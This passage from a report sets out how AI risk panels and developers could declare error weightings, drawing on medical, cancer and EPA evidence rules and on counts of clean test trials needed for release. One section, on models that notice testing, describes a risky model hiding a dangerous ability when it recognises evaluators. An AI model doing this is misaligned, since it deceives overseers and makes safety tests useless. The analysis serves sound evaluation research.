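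Alternatively, the panel could put a short label on each finding, such as "Probability 60%, bar 50%, errors weighted equally". A reader who turns straight to the chapter on jobs would see it, and a journalist could quote it. Kaur's template works like this, since testers complete it once for each category of harm and each model. But labelling every finding would take a long time, because a report with 200 findings would need 200 discussions of *L*. It would also give members 200 chances to adjust a bar until the finding came out as they wished. Panels would do better to label only the findings on which people with different but reasonable weightings would reach different results.

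With a table, the panel would show which findings it would state under several weightings. Elliott says that transparency should ideally let others understand how the results would have differed if the scientists had made important judgements differently, and a table does this for the choice of bar. Here is one for three versions of the employment claim, with invented probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Probability | *L* = 1/4 (bar 80%) | *L* = 1 (bar 50%) | *L* = 4 (bar 20%) | Break-even *L* |
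|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer young US workers hold exposed jobs, relative to other workers | 90% | stated | stated | stated | 1/9 |
| AI has reduced the number of young US workers in exposed jobs | 60% | withheld | stated | stated | 2/3 |
| AI has done so in most rich countries | 25% | withheld | withheld | stated | 3 |

The last column may be the most useful. The condition for stating a finding, *p* > 1/(1 + *L*), is equivalent to *L* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a probability of 60%, the break-even ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. A minister can then decide without an exact loss ratio, as long as she can judge whether missing a real loss of jobs would be more than two-thirds as bad as announcing a false one.

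Even a good table covers only the final judgement. That judgement depends on earlier choices, such as which jobs count as exposed and which workers count as young, and different choices might have changed the 60%. The panel could add a row for a second definition of exposure, but it can't do so for every choice, and Elliott concedes that complete disclosure is impossible. Outsiders who disagree with how researchers analysed the data may be able to reanalyse it, but if they object to which data the researchers collected, they will usually need a new study.

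The panel also has to choose the columns, and some readers will want a weighting far outside them. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that this rate might serve as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. If the panel stated a risk as a finding whenever its probability reached one in 10 million, *L* would be about 10 million, and the panel would have to announce many risks that it was almost certain were not real. Price is writing about when to take a risk seriously, which requires much less evidence than presenting it as established. A panel could sensibly set a low bar for listing a risk as worth investigating and a higher one for stating it as a finding, provided that it labels each list clearly.

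These designs work well together. A panel could put a short policy with two or three classes of harm at the front of its report, and a table of break-even ratios beside its main findings. A busy reader would need only the policy, and anyone who disagreed with it could use the table.

### When readers would use the finding differently

How bad an error is depends on what readers do with the finding, and one finding has many readers. In Metzen's vaccine example, medical experts assess safety with public health in mind, while some sceptics are concerned about their own health. Both groups could accept the same estimate of the side effects and still want different thresholds for calling a vaccine safe.

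Suppose two ministries will act on the employment finding if the panel states it and do nothing otherwise. The education ministry would fund apprenticeships, which are cheap and would do some good even if AI had eliminated no jobs. The finance ministry would tax firms that replace junior staff with AI, which would do a lot of damage if AI were not the cause of job losses. The losses below are all in the same arbitrary unit.

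| Decision | Cost of a missed risk | Cost of a false alarm | *L* | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund apprenticeships | 4 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Tax firms | 10 | 40 | 1/4 | 80% |
| Both together | 14 | 41 | 0.34 | 75% |

At a probability of 60%, the government should fund the apprenticeships but not impose the tax. If the panel can only state the finding or withhold it, both ministries will act or neither will. Stating it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 41 = 16.4 and withholding it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so the panel should withhold it, and the apprenticeships will go unfunded. If the panel instead reported the 60% and each ministry applied its own threshold, the expected loss would fall to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4.

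To combine two decisions, the panel needs more than a ratio for each. It must add up their losses in a common unit, and the decision with the larger stakes will dominate the total. Averaging the two ratios would avoid the need for a common unit but give the wrong threshold, 32%.

This is a serious problem for a panel that hopes to find the correct value of *L*. It is a weaker objection to declaring a value, because a panel that keeps its bar secret has the same varied readers and gives them no way to adjust. With a table, each ministry can find its own column. Metzen describes similar advice about floods. Experts give a city manager one projection that includes worst-case scenarios and another that includes only the more plausible ones. Using the first may lead to expensive and unnecessary defences, and the manager decides whether to accept that risk.

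However, many people will never look at a table. A student choosing a degree will probably see only a headline, so the panel still needs a default bar for its headline findings. It should state the use it had in mind, for example "We set this bar for decisions about public spending on training". Navaie wants researchers to set conditions for relying on their claims, and this would be one such condition. If a finance minister then cited the finding to support a tax, her opponents could point out that the panel had not considered that use.

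### Ranges and rankings

Some members will refuse to write "*L* = 1/4" because they do not know whether the right figure is a quarter or a third. They could give a range instead. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) does this for probabilities in an example where an evaluator who is unsure of a 40% estimate that a model will produce inaccurate information might put the probability between 25% and 50%.

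A range for the loss ratio works well when both ends lead to the same decision about the finding. If the panel puts *L* between 1 and 4, its bar lies between 50% and 20%, and it states the employment finding either way. If it puts *L* between 1/2 and 2, the bar lies between 67% and 33%, and the finding's 60% probability falls inside that range. The panel should then report that its weighting does not determine whether to state the finding, which is more informative than choosing a number to force an answer.

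The panel can also give the probability as a range, such as 50% to 70%. Anyone whose *L* is above 1 should then want the finding stated, and anyone whose *L* is below about 0.43 should want it withheld. For people in between, the choice depends on which end of the panel's range is closer to the truth. Members may widen their ranges to avoid criticism. An *L* between 1/10 and 10 would offend almost nobody, but it allows any bar from 9% to 91%.

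A panel can declare even less by saying only which error is worse, and sometimes that is enough. If it considers a missed risk worse, its bar is below 50%, so it must state the employment finding at 60%. But if it considers a false alarm worse, its bar is above 50%, and readers can't tell whether it should state the finding at 60%. If a false alarm is only slightly worse (*L* = 0.9), the bar is 53% and the panel states the finding. If a false alarm is four times as bad, the panel withholds it.

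A panel can also rank its risks by how much worse it would be to miss each one than to raise a false alarm about it. If loss of control ranks above loss of jobs, it must have a lower evidence threshold. A panel that stated a finding about jobs at 60% but withheld one about loss of control at 60% would have contradicted its own ranking, and readers could show this without knowing either ratio. Rankings are better for checking a panel's consistency than for explaining a single finding. A rough range or a break-even ratio explains a single finding better, and neither requires false precision.

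### Boilerplate

Any required statement can turn into a paragraph that people copy from one report to the next. Navaie warns that even well-written obligations can become "checklist-filling". Navaie reports a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (research on keeping AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people), in which nine contained a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk. Navaie also reports a separate audit of eight papers, in which scores were near zero for more structured accounts of uncertainty, such as a list of assumptions, known gaps and ways the claim could fail. The samples are tiny, and Navaie scored the ten papers alone, but the pattern is plausible because admitting to limitations in general is much easier than committing to something specific.

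Panel members might also invent their reasons. Metzen discusses philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that experts whose real reasons are hard for outsiders to follow may make up others for the public, which often leaves their reports uninformative or evasive. Members who felt that the employment evidence was "not there yet" could withhold the finding and fill in *L* = 1/4 afterwards because the form requires a number. They should be free to write instead that they relied on their field's usual standard and did not weigh the errors, since that would tell readers more than an invented ratio.

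A declaration is boilerplate if someone who knows the panel's probability for a finding can't work out from the declaration whether the panel stated that finding. If the declared bar is 50% and the probability is 60%, a reader can tell that the panel stated it. "We took a balanced and appropriately precautionary approach" fails this test because it fits either result. Navaie's code includes spot audits and a public channel for corrections, and an auditor could apply the test to a random sample of a panel's findings.

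The sample would have to include findings that the panel withheld. Otherwise a panel could declare a threshold of 50%, leave out awkward findings above it, and pass every audit. The panel should therefore list the hypotheses it considered, with the probability it gave each one, and publish the list with the report.

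## How do health and environmental assessors state their thresholds?

Assessors of medicines, carcinogens and pollutants have published rules for judging evidence for decades, and AI panels could copy parts of them. Medical reviewers state how large an effect must be before it matters. The World Health Organization's cancer agency publishes its rules for turning grades of evidence into a classification. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the assumptions it makes when evidence is lacking. Of the three, the EPA is the most open about which error it tries harder to avoid.

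### GRADE and the size of an effect

Reviewers who summarise medical research often use a method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, such as deaths or headaches, they rate their certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists the reasons for changing a rating. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials may be biased, contradict one another, address a slightly different question or give an imprecise result, or if unfavourable trials probably went unpublished. They can also raise a rating, for example when larger doses have larger effects. How strongly to recommend the treatment is a separate decision.

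Reviewers also have to say what they are certain of. According to *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews*, the GRADE Working Group, which develops the method, defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range. That threshold is a size of effect, such as "at least 15 more patients in 100 improve". "Size threshold" is a clearer name for it, because an evidence threshold is how sure a panel must be before it states a finding.

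Moving the size threshold can change the rating of the same evidence. Suppose trials of a migraine drug find that 18 more patients in 100 improve with it than without it. The 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how precise the estimate is, runs from 6 to 30. The trials have no other weaknesses.

| Claim | Does the interval cross the size threshold? | Chance that the claim is true | Certainty |
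|---|---|---|---|
| The drug helps at least some patients (threshold 0) | no | 99.8% | high |
| It helps at least 5 more patients in 100 | no | 98% | high |
| It helps at least 15 more patients in 100 | yes | 69% | moderate |

The chances assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve and that nobody knows anything else about the drug. *Efficacy and safety of multiple treatments for small hepatocellular carcinoma*, a review of liver cancer treatments, applies the same test to relative risks. It counts a result as imprecise if its interval crosses 0.83 or 1.20. A treatment that cut the death rate by 25%, with an interval from 10% to 38%, would clearly save lives, but the review would count the result as imprecise because the true reduction might be less than 17%.

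The certainty rating then determines the wording. *European Headache Federation (EHF) critical re-appraisal and meta-analysis of oral drugs* states high-certainty results without qualification, uses "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty, and calls the rest "very uncertain". The UN AI panel could likewise give "may" and "could" fixed meanings in a short list at the front of its report.

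### Where the values enter

The headache reviewers found no established size thresholds for migraine, so they agreed on their own and used them to judge whether a drug had no effect that mattered. They counted a benefit as important if 15 more patients in 100 had their migraine days cut by at least half, and a harm as important if 2 more in 100 stopped treatment because of side effects. These figures imply that one patient who stops treatment because of side effects matters about as much as seven or eight who improve. Someone with severe migraine might well disagree with that weighting, which she can work out because the reviewers published their figures.

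*Efficacy and safety of botulinum toxin type a for upper-limb essential tremor* sets a threshold of 10 percentage points for treatment side effects in general but 2 points for serious adverse events, and states that these figures are specific to the review. *Covered Self-Expandable Metallic Stents versus Multiple Plastic Stents for Benign Biliary Strictures* calls its 15-point threshold "arbitrary" and reports that five gastroenterologists chose it.

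Reviewers make these values most explicit in what GRADE calls a "fully contextualised" rating, which they use when working with a panel that will issue a guideline or make a decision. For *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis*, a guideline panel identified nine critical outcomes. The reviewers gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is to live in that state of health. They took the utilities from published research where possible and otherwise relied on the panel's judgement. They used these utilities to calculate the boundaries between trivial, small, moderate and large effects.

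The worse an outcome is, the smaller the change in its frequency that matters. As a simplified example, suppose a relapse lowers a patient's utility by 0.2 and losing the ability to walk lowers it by 0.6. If the panel considers 6 extra relapses per 100 patients the smallest number that matters, the equivalent threshold is 2 extra patients per 100 losing the ability to walk, because 6 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.6.

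GRADE reviewers therefore declare how bad the outcomes are, but not how bad it would be to make a mistake about them, because a convention sets that. In the migraine example, the reviewers drop the word "probably" only if the whole 95% interval lies beyond the size threshold, so they are about 97.5% sure that the effect exceeds it. Under the formula for the evidence threshold, 1/(1 + *L*), this implies that wrongly dropping "probably" is 39 times as bad as wrongly keeping it. The ratio is the same whether the outcome is a headache or a death, and whatever utilities the panel assigned.

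Reviews that do not feed into a guideline usually use a non-contextualised rating, often with the size threshold set at zero. AI panels that are not allowed to recommend policy are in a similar position, but they could still publish a few size thresholds and rate their certainty for each. On biological weapons, for example, the UN panel could have reported high certainty that AI lowers the expertise needed and low certainty that the effect is large, and defined "large".

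### The cancer agency's rules

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) convenes groups of independent experts to decide whether chemicals, occupations and other exposures can cause cancer. Its Preamble (IARC, 2019) sets out the rules for these decisions. The experts identify hazards, meaning agents that can cause cancer, and do not estimate how much cancer a given exposure would cause, so in GRADE's terms IARC sets its size threshold at zero.

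The experts grade three kinds of evidence separately, then combine the grades. Evidence from studies of people is "sufficient" if the experts have ruled out chance, bias and confounding (another cause that explains the pattern) "with reasonable confidence". It is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but they could not rule those out. Evidence from animals is normally sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. The third kind is evidence about mechanisms, such as whether the agent damages DNA.

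| Studies of people | Studies of animals | Evidence on mechanisms | Usual classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Less than strong | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
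| Inadequate | Sufficient | Less than strong | Group 2B |

The experts may also place an agent in Group 1 without sufficient evidence from studies of people if the animal evidence is sufficient and there is strong evidence of a carcinogenic mechanism in people exposed to it. In exceptional cases they may depart from the rules if they explain why. If they disagree substantially, they may publish the alternative interpretations and say how much support each had.

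Anyone who knows the three grades can work out which group the rules normally assign, so the rules are less like boilerplate than a promise of "balance" would be. But IARC warns that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative meaning, unlike the terms on the UN climate panel's likelihood scale. Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic") describes the strength of the evidence, so a reader cannot convert it into a probability.

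The rules also require less evidence to call an agent a possible cause of cancer than to report that it does not cause cancer. Limited evidence from people is enough by itself for "possibly carcinogenic". To report evidence that an agent does *not* cause cancer in people, the experts need several high-quality studies that agree with one another, cover every level of exposure people are known to encounter and leave little room for error. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because no study can exclude a tiny effect. The rest seems to reflect a view that a missed risk is worse than a false alarm. IARC hints at this view when it explains that it names hazards even where the risk appears low, because exposure may be widespread and nobody has measured it in many populations. However, IARC does not state how it weighs the two errors.

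### The glyphosate dispute

In March 2015 a group of IARC experts classified glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the European Union, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people.

IARC and EFSA both drew conclusions about the cancer hazard. Their disagreement therefore does not come from the difference people often cite, which is that IARC usually assesses hazards and regulators usually assess risks.

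IARC's rules let a reader who knows no toxicology see that IARC and EFSA disagreed about how to grade the evidence on glyphosate. IARC's experts graded it as limited in people, sufficient in animals and strong on mechanisms. Those grades lead to Group 2A under both the version of the rules they used, IARC's *Preamble* (2006), and the 2019 version. Under the 2019 rules, a critic would have to reject at least two of the three grades to move glyphosate down to Group 2B. EFSA in effect rejected all three. It considered the human evidence very limited and inconclusive, found no convincing evidence that glyphosate caused tumours in rodents, and thought it unlikely to damage DNA.

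IARC and EFSA disagreed partly because IARC considered both glyphosate and the commercial weedkillers that contain it, whereas EFSA considered glyphosate alone. If another ingredient damages DNA, both bodies could be right. They also had different data, because EFSA used unpublished company studies and IARC relies on publicly available evidence.

But they also read some of the same rodent studies differently, partly because their thresholds differed. IARC's experts gave weight to tumour rates that rose with the dose. The European assessors put more weight on comparing each dosed group with the undosed animals, and on whether the tumour rates were within the range for untreated animals in other experiments. A trend test can detect a gradual rise even when no single comparison is statistically significant. Assessors who also want a significant comparison require stronger evidence, so they will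 raise fewer false alarms but miss more carcinogens.

Published definitions could not settle this, because IARC and EFSA applied similar definitions differently. European law defines "sufficient" and "limited" evidence in almost the same words as IARC, including the phrase "reasonable confidence". It also allows regulators to classify a substance as a suspected carcinogen on limited evidence from either people or animals, so EFSA could hardly have accepted IARC's grades and still recommended no classification.

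So the rules showed readers where the two bodies disagreed but not why. A minister could not tell whether EFSA's assessors found the tumour evidence less convincing or were more worried about condemning a harmless product. To tell, she would have needed to know how much confidence each body considered "reasonable" and which mistake it thought worse.

### Default assumptions at the EPA

The EPA often has to estimate the risk from a chemical that nobody has studied in people at the doses they receive. It fills such gaps with default assumptions, an approach that goes back to the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The committee that wrote it recognised that choosing these assumptions was partly a policy decision. It defined a default as the option that policy favours when there is no "data to the contrary". It wanted agencies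 to specify defaults for general use, so that nobody could manipulate the result for a particular chemical.

The cancer guidelines in the EPA's *Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) contain two especially important defaults. Unless there is good evidence otherwise, assessors assume that a chemical that causes tumours in animals can also cause them in people, and that the risk falls in a straight line with the dose, reaching zero only at zero dose. The EPA explains that its main goal is to protect human health, so its estimates should be "more likely to overstate than understate" the danger.

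A default of this kind treats one error as worse than another without giving a number. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 10% of rats at a dose equivalent to 100 units in people, and 10 million people receive 0.01 units. On the straight-line assumption, each person's risk is 1 in 100,000, so about 100 people will develop cancer. If the chemical has a safe dose above 0.01 units, nobody will. As with dioxin, the rat study can't show which is true. If the EPA wrongly assumes a straight line, companies will pay to remove a harmless trace of the chemical, but if it wrongly assumes a safe dose, about 100 people will get cancer. By choosing the straight line, the EPA treats wrongly assuming a safe dose as the worse error.

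How much worse the EPA considers a missed risk than a false alarm depends on how strong the evidence for a safe dose must be before it abandons the straight-line default. If it keeps the default until it is 95% sure that a safe dose exists, it is acting on a chance of real risk as low as 5%, which implies that it treats a missed risk as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it needs to be only 75% sure, the ratio is 3.

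In 2005 the EPA declined to set step-by-step criteria, calling them "neither possible nor desirable". It also admitted that when assessors use a single set of procedures, officials who rely on the assessments may struggle to tell how much protection is built in. To address this, it encouraged assessors to present alternative calculations when these had strong biological support.

### When to abandon a default

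Specialists already disagreed about how firmly to keep to defaults. *Default and Inference Options* (Wilson, 1998) described one group that wanted protective defaults, which only a substantial body of evidence could displace, and another that wanted defaults to reflect scientific consensus.

In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Academy of Sciences committee observed that any set of default assumptions weighs overestimates of risk against underestimates, even if it treats them as equally bad. The committee agreed with the EPA that a checklist would not work, but thought that the lack of clear standards made decisions look arbitrary and discouraged research, since companies and scientists could not know what evidence would be enough. It recommended that the EPA replace a default only when an alternative is "clearly superior". It compared this standard to proof beyond reasonable doubt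 and to the 5% significance level, but warned against treating it as a number.

The EPA had already written criteria for departing from its default in a few cases. For example, it disregards kidney tumours in male rats if a protein that builds up in their kidneys is largely responsible. To show this, assessors need evidence of three specific changes in the kidney, as well as results from mice and female rats. A company that wants to challenge the default therefore knows which experiments to run.

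How protective a default is also depends on how often assessors set it aside. A 1996 law requires the EPA to apply an additional tenfold safety factor for children when it sets pesticide limits, unless it has enough evidence to justify a different figure. In 48 of 59 cases, the EPA found the full factor unnecessary. Those decisions may all have been right, but a reader who knew only the default would have overestimated how much caution the EPA applied. When the EPA used data on boron to reduce the overall safety factor from 100 to 66, its outside reviewers largely approved, but an environmental group feared that the agency would soon abandon defaults on a "scrap of evidence".

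The gap has not closed. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the EPA published online the default values it uses to estimate worker exposure to new chemicals and the chemicals' release into the environment. *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA*, a commentary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, welcomed the move but said the more important question was when the EPA would depart from the defaults.

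Cautious defaults can also compound. The EPA's *Summary Response to Public Comments* reports that people who commented on the 2005 guidelines worried about the combined effect of several cautious assumptions. If each of three assumptions overstated the risk threefold, the final estimate would be 27 times too high, although nobody had chosen that margin. In practice the excess may be smaller. The National Academy of Sciences committee noted that estimates from animals generally agree with those from studies of people, and that in several cases the animal estimates were not cautious at all. An agency should still report the combined effect, because readers can't infer it from a list of separate defaults.

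The most serious problem the committee found was that the EPA relied on assumptions it had never stated, which the committee called "missing defaults". With few exceptions, the EPA treats a chemical that nobody has tested adequately as if it posed no risk worth regulating. To allow for gaps in the evidence on other chemicals, assessors divide the dose that seemed safe in a study by a series of uncertainty factors. If these multiply to more than 3,000, the EPA considers the uncertainty too great and sets no safe level. As a result, the EPA understates the risk from many chemicals it has not studied, even though it prefers to overstate the risk from those it has.

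### What an AI panel could borrow

| System | What it declares about the evidence threshold | What it declares about the error weighting | What readers still have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Levels of certainty, and the effect size they refer to | How bad the outcomes are, in fully contextualised ratings | How bad a mistaken rating would be |
| IARC | Rules that turn grades of evidence into groups | Nothing explicit | How much confidence is "reasonable" |
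| EPA | Criteria for departing from a few defaults | Which error is worse, but not by how much | What evidence would displace the other defaults |

GRADE's size thresholds and fixed vocabulary would suit AI panels well, but its preference for randomised trials could mislead them. Researchers can test an AI tutor by giving it to a random half of a school's pupils, but they can't run a trial that gives attack tools to criminals. A panel that ranked evidence this way would tend to report AI's benefits with more certainty than its harms, simply because the benefits are easier to test.

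IARC's separate grades are a better model for mixed evidence. A panel assessing whether AI agents raise the rate of successful cyberattacks could separately grade the evidence from real attacks, from controlled tests, and on how agents help an attacker. The reports of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks would probably count as limited evidence, since the same people might have succeeded without AI. If agents also reliably broke into realistic test networks, a panel using a rule like IARC's would conclude that AI agents "probably" raise the rate. A panel that distrusted such tests would write "possibly", and readers could see that the two panels disagreed about the tests. Each panel would also have to explain what makes a test good enough, to avoid repeating the glyphosate dispute.

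Those grades would go out of date quickly. Rats have changed little since 1978, but developers may replace an AI model within months after it is tested, and defenders improve their systems too. A panel should therefore record which models each grade covers and when it will review the grade.

Default assumptions can help fill the remaining gaps in evidence. A panel might assume that an agent that can break into a realistic test network can also break into a real one with similar defences. This would sometimes cause a false alarm, because real networks have staff who notice intruders. The panel could say in advance that it would drop the assumption if, for example, two independent studies found that agents which succeeded in tests usually failed against defended networks.

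A panel should also look for its own missing defaults. If it reports only the dangerous abilities that testers have found, readers may assume that a model lacks the abilities nobody has tested for. Listing the untested abilities next to the findings would correct that impression without requiring the panel to estimate any probabilities.

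## How does an error weighting change what a test of an AI model must show?

When developers argue that a model is safe enough to release, part of their evidence is usually a test in which nothing went wrong, such as one where the model gave no harmful answers to several hundred dangerous requests. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. In July 2026, Kaur showed how to turn such a weighting into a minimum number of trials.

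### From a loss ratio to a number of trials

The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model's harm rate, the share of dangerous requests that it answers harmfully. Suppose the rate is either a risky 1% or an acceptable 0.5%. (Kaur usually makes the risky rate twice the acceptable one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that developers most often claim in safety reports.)

The prior odds are the developer's estimate, before the test, of the probability that the model is risky divided by the probability that it is acceptable. They are 1 if the developer thinks the two are equally likely, and 0.1 if it thinks the model is ten times as likely to be acceptable as risky.

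The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of getting it from a risky model divided by the probability of getting it from an acceptable one. Multiplying the prior odds that a model is risky by this ratio gives the odds after the test. If a risky model gives a harmless answer 99% of the time and an acceptable model does so 99.5% of the time, one harmless answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.995, which lowers the odds by only about 0.5%. If the trials are independent, their ratios multiply, so *n* harmless answers in *n* trials have a likelihood ratio of (0.99/0.995)<sup>*n*</sup>.

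With a loss ratio of *L*, the developer may release the model once the odds that it is risky are no higher than 1 to *L*, so the test has to satisfy

prior odds × likelihood ratio ≤ 1/*L*,

or, after dividing both sides by the prior odds,

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × prior odds).

If *L* is 100 and the prior odds are even, a clean result must lower the odds by a factor of 100. This requires *n* to be at least ln(100)/ln(0.995/0.99), which is 914.1, so the developer needs 915 clean trials. The table gives the number of trials needed for other inputs, with the acceptable harm rate always half the risky one.

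| *L* | Prior odds | Required likelihood ratio | Clean trials if the risky rate is 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | even | 1/100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10 | even | 1/10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 1 to 10 | 1/10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 1 to 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of trials needed depends far more on the harm rate than on the weighting. A harm that is ten times as rare needs about ten times as many trials, whereas raising *L* from 10 to 100 only doubles the number. At a harm rate of 1%, each doubling of *L* adds about 138 trials, so people who can't agree whether *L* should be 100 or 200 could settle the dispute by running the extra trials.

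How much a test must show depends on the developer's prior odds that the model is unsafe, as well as on *L*. Suppose three developers all declare that *L* is 100, so each must get the probability that its model is unsafe down to 1/(1 + *L*), or about 1%. One starts from even odds and needs 915 clean trials. Another, whose previous models were safe, starts from odds of 1 to 10 and needs 458. The third starts from 1 to 100, which already meets the threshold, so it doesn't need to test at all.

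This means a company that has publicly committed to a high *L* can still avoid an expensive test by assuming beforehand that its model is unlikely to be risky. The company should therefore base its prior odds on something outsiders can check, such as the share of its earlier models that turned out to be risky. If that share was one in 11, the prior odds of risk are 1 to 10. A more capable successor may be more likely to be risky than the record suggests, so the company could also report how many trials it would have needed if it had started from even odds.

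Choosing the acceptable rate is also a value judgement. With *L* at 100, even odds and a risky rate of 1%, a developer who defines "acceptable" as 0.1% needs 509 clean trials, and one who defines it as 0.9% needs 4,562. The second developer needs more trials because a harm rate of 0.9% is harder to distinguish from 1%.

### Acceptable models will often fail

All these figures assume a test that produces no harmful answers, and few tests will. A model with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% would complete 915 trials without a harmful answer only about 1% of the time. A developer who required a clean result would therefore wrongly hold back about 99 in 100 such models.

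The same calculation can allow for some harmful answers. A harmful answer is twice as likely to come from the risky model, so each one doubles the odds that the model is risky, and the developer needs about 138 harmless answers to cancel it. In a test of 4,000 trials, a developer with *L* at 100 and even prior odds could accept a model that gave up to 22 harmful answers. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% would then pass about seven times in ten.

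The loss ratio determines what a developer should conclude from a result, but not how large a test to plan. A small test is cheap, but a developer who relies on one will hold back many acceptable models because it can't produce enough evidence to clear them.

### Dependent trials, rare harms and models that notice

The trials have to be roughly independent, but often they are not, because testers generate many prompts from the same template and a model that refuses one version of a request will tend to refuse the others. Suppose the prompts come in families of ten, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1. Under a standard correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, the developer must divide the number of prompts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The 915 prompts then count as about 482, and the developer needs about 1,740 to match 915 independent ones. If an expert asks a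 model 100 questions and chooses each one based on the previous answers, all 100 together count as one trial.

Even the published counts can be hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude 2, it reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a harmful response. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the figure that matters most to the users who receive them.

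A developer also needs to know roughly how rare the harm is. If the harm rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, 915 clean trials have a likelihood ratio of about 0.96, so they hardly change the odds. For chemical and biological weapons, the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. Kaur assumes that a developer could run at most 100,000 trials. With *L* at 100 and even odds, even 100,000 clean trials could not clear a model of a harm much rarer than 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts.

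For very rare harms, better testers help more than extra prompts. Suppose a team of experts would get a harmful result from a risky model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Three independent failures bring it down to 1/729, easily enough for *L* = 100 and even odds. But if the experts would get a harmful result from an acceptable model 85% of the time, they would have to fail 12 times to provide enough evidence.

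A developer should therefore publish both success rates. To estimate the 90%, the experts have to try their methods on a model they know has the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often testers succeed against them.

Repeating a test helps much less if a model behaves better whenever it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a risky model would notice what the experts were doing and hide its ability on every attempt. The probability that three attempts all fail is then about 5% for a risky model and 73% for an acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.07. That is good enough for a developer with *L* at 10 and even odds, but not for one with *L* at 100. Further attempts won't help, because the 5% chance that the model hides its ability stays the same. A developer who gives more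 weight to missed risks may therefore need a different kind of evidence, such as a study of whether the model can tell when people are testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Finally, testers may ask the wrong questions. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular test suites with 9,089 requests from real users and found clear differences. This is weak evidence against the suites, since they are meant to resemble attacks and most users are not attackers. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to check whether the suites resemble them, and there does not seem to be one.

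### Risk limits, safety margins and reporting standards

Few of the thresholds that companies and regulators have published for AI models concern the strength of evidence. In 2024, most developers' thresholds were capability thresholds, which name abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that companies also adopt risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. These are common in other industries. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

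A limit of this kind implies an error weighting if a company treats its estimate as a probability and acts on it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model despite a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will acquire a biological weapon. If the company would accept no larger increase, it would be treating someone acquiring the weapon as about 10,000 times as bad as withholding the model.

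But a risk threshold does not specify how sure the company must be that it is under the limit. If its best estimate is 0.005%, but the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, the company still needs a rule for deciding whether it has met the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider how cautious to be under such uncertainty a value judgement, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make such judgements. They do not propose an evidence threshold or a particular weighting of errors. Because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable, they advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and not to base a release decision on risk thresholds alone.

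They also saw that a threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse a risk afterwards, but gives it a reason to produce low estimates, since it can still adjust the number it compares with the threshold. The same problem arises with prior odds.

How strict a threshold should be also depends on how many harms a company tests for. Koessler and colleagues note that the fewer scenarios a threshold covers, the stricter it should be. Suppose a developer tests a model for ten unrelated harms and clears it of each one when the probability that it poses that harm falls to 1%. The chance that at least one of the ten judgements is wrong could then be almost 10%. A declaration that gave only the threshold for each harm would make the model look safer than it is.

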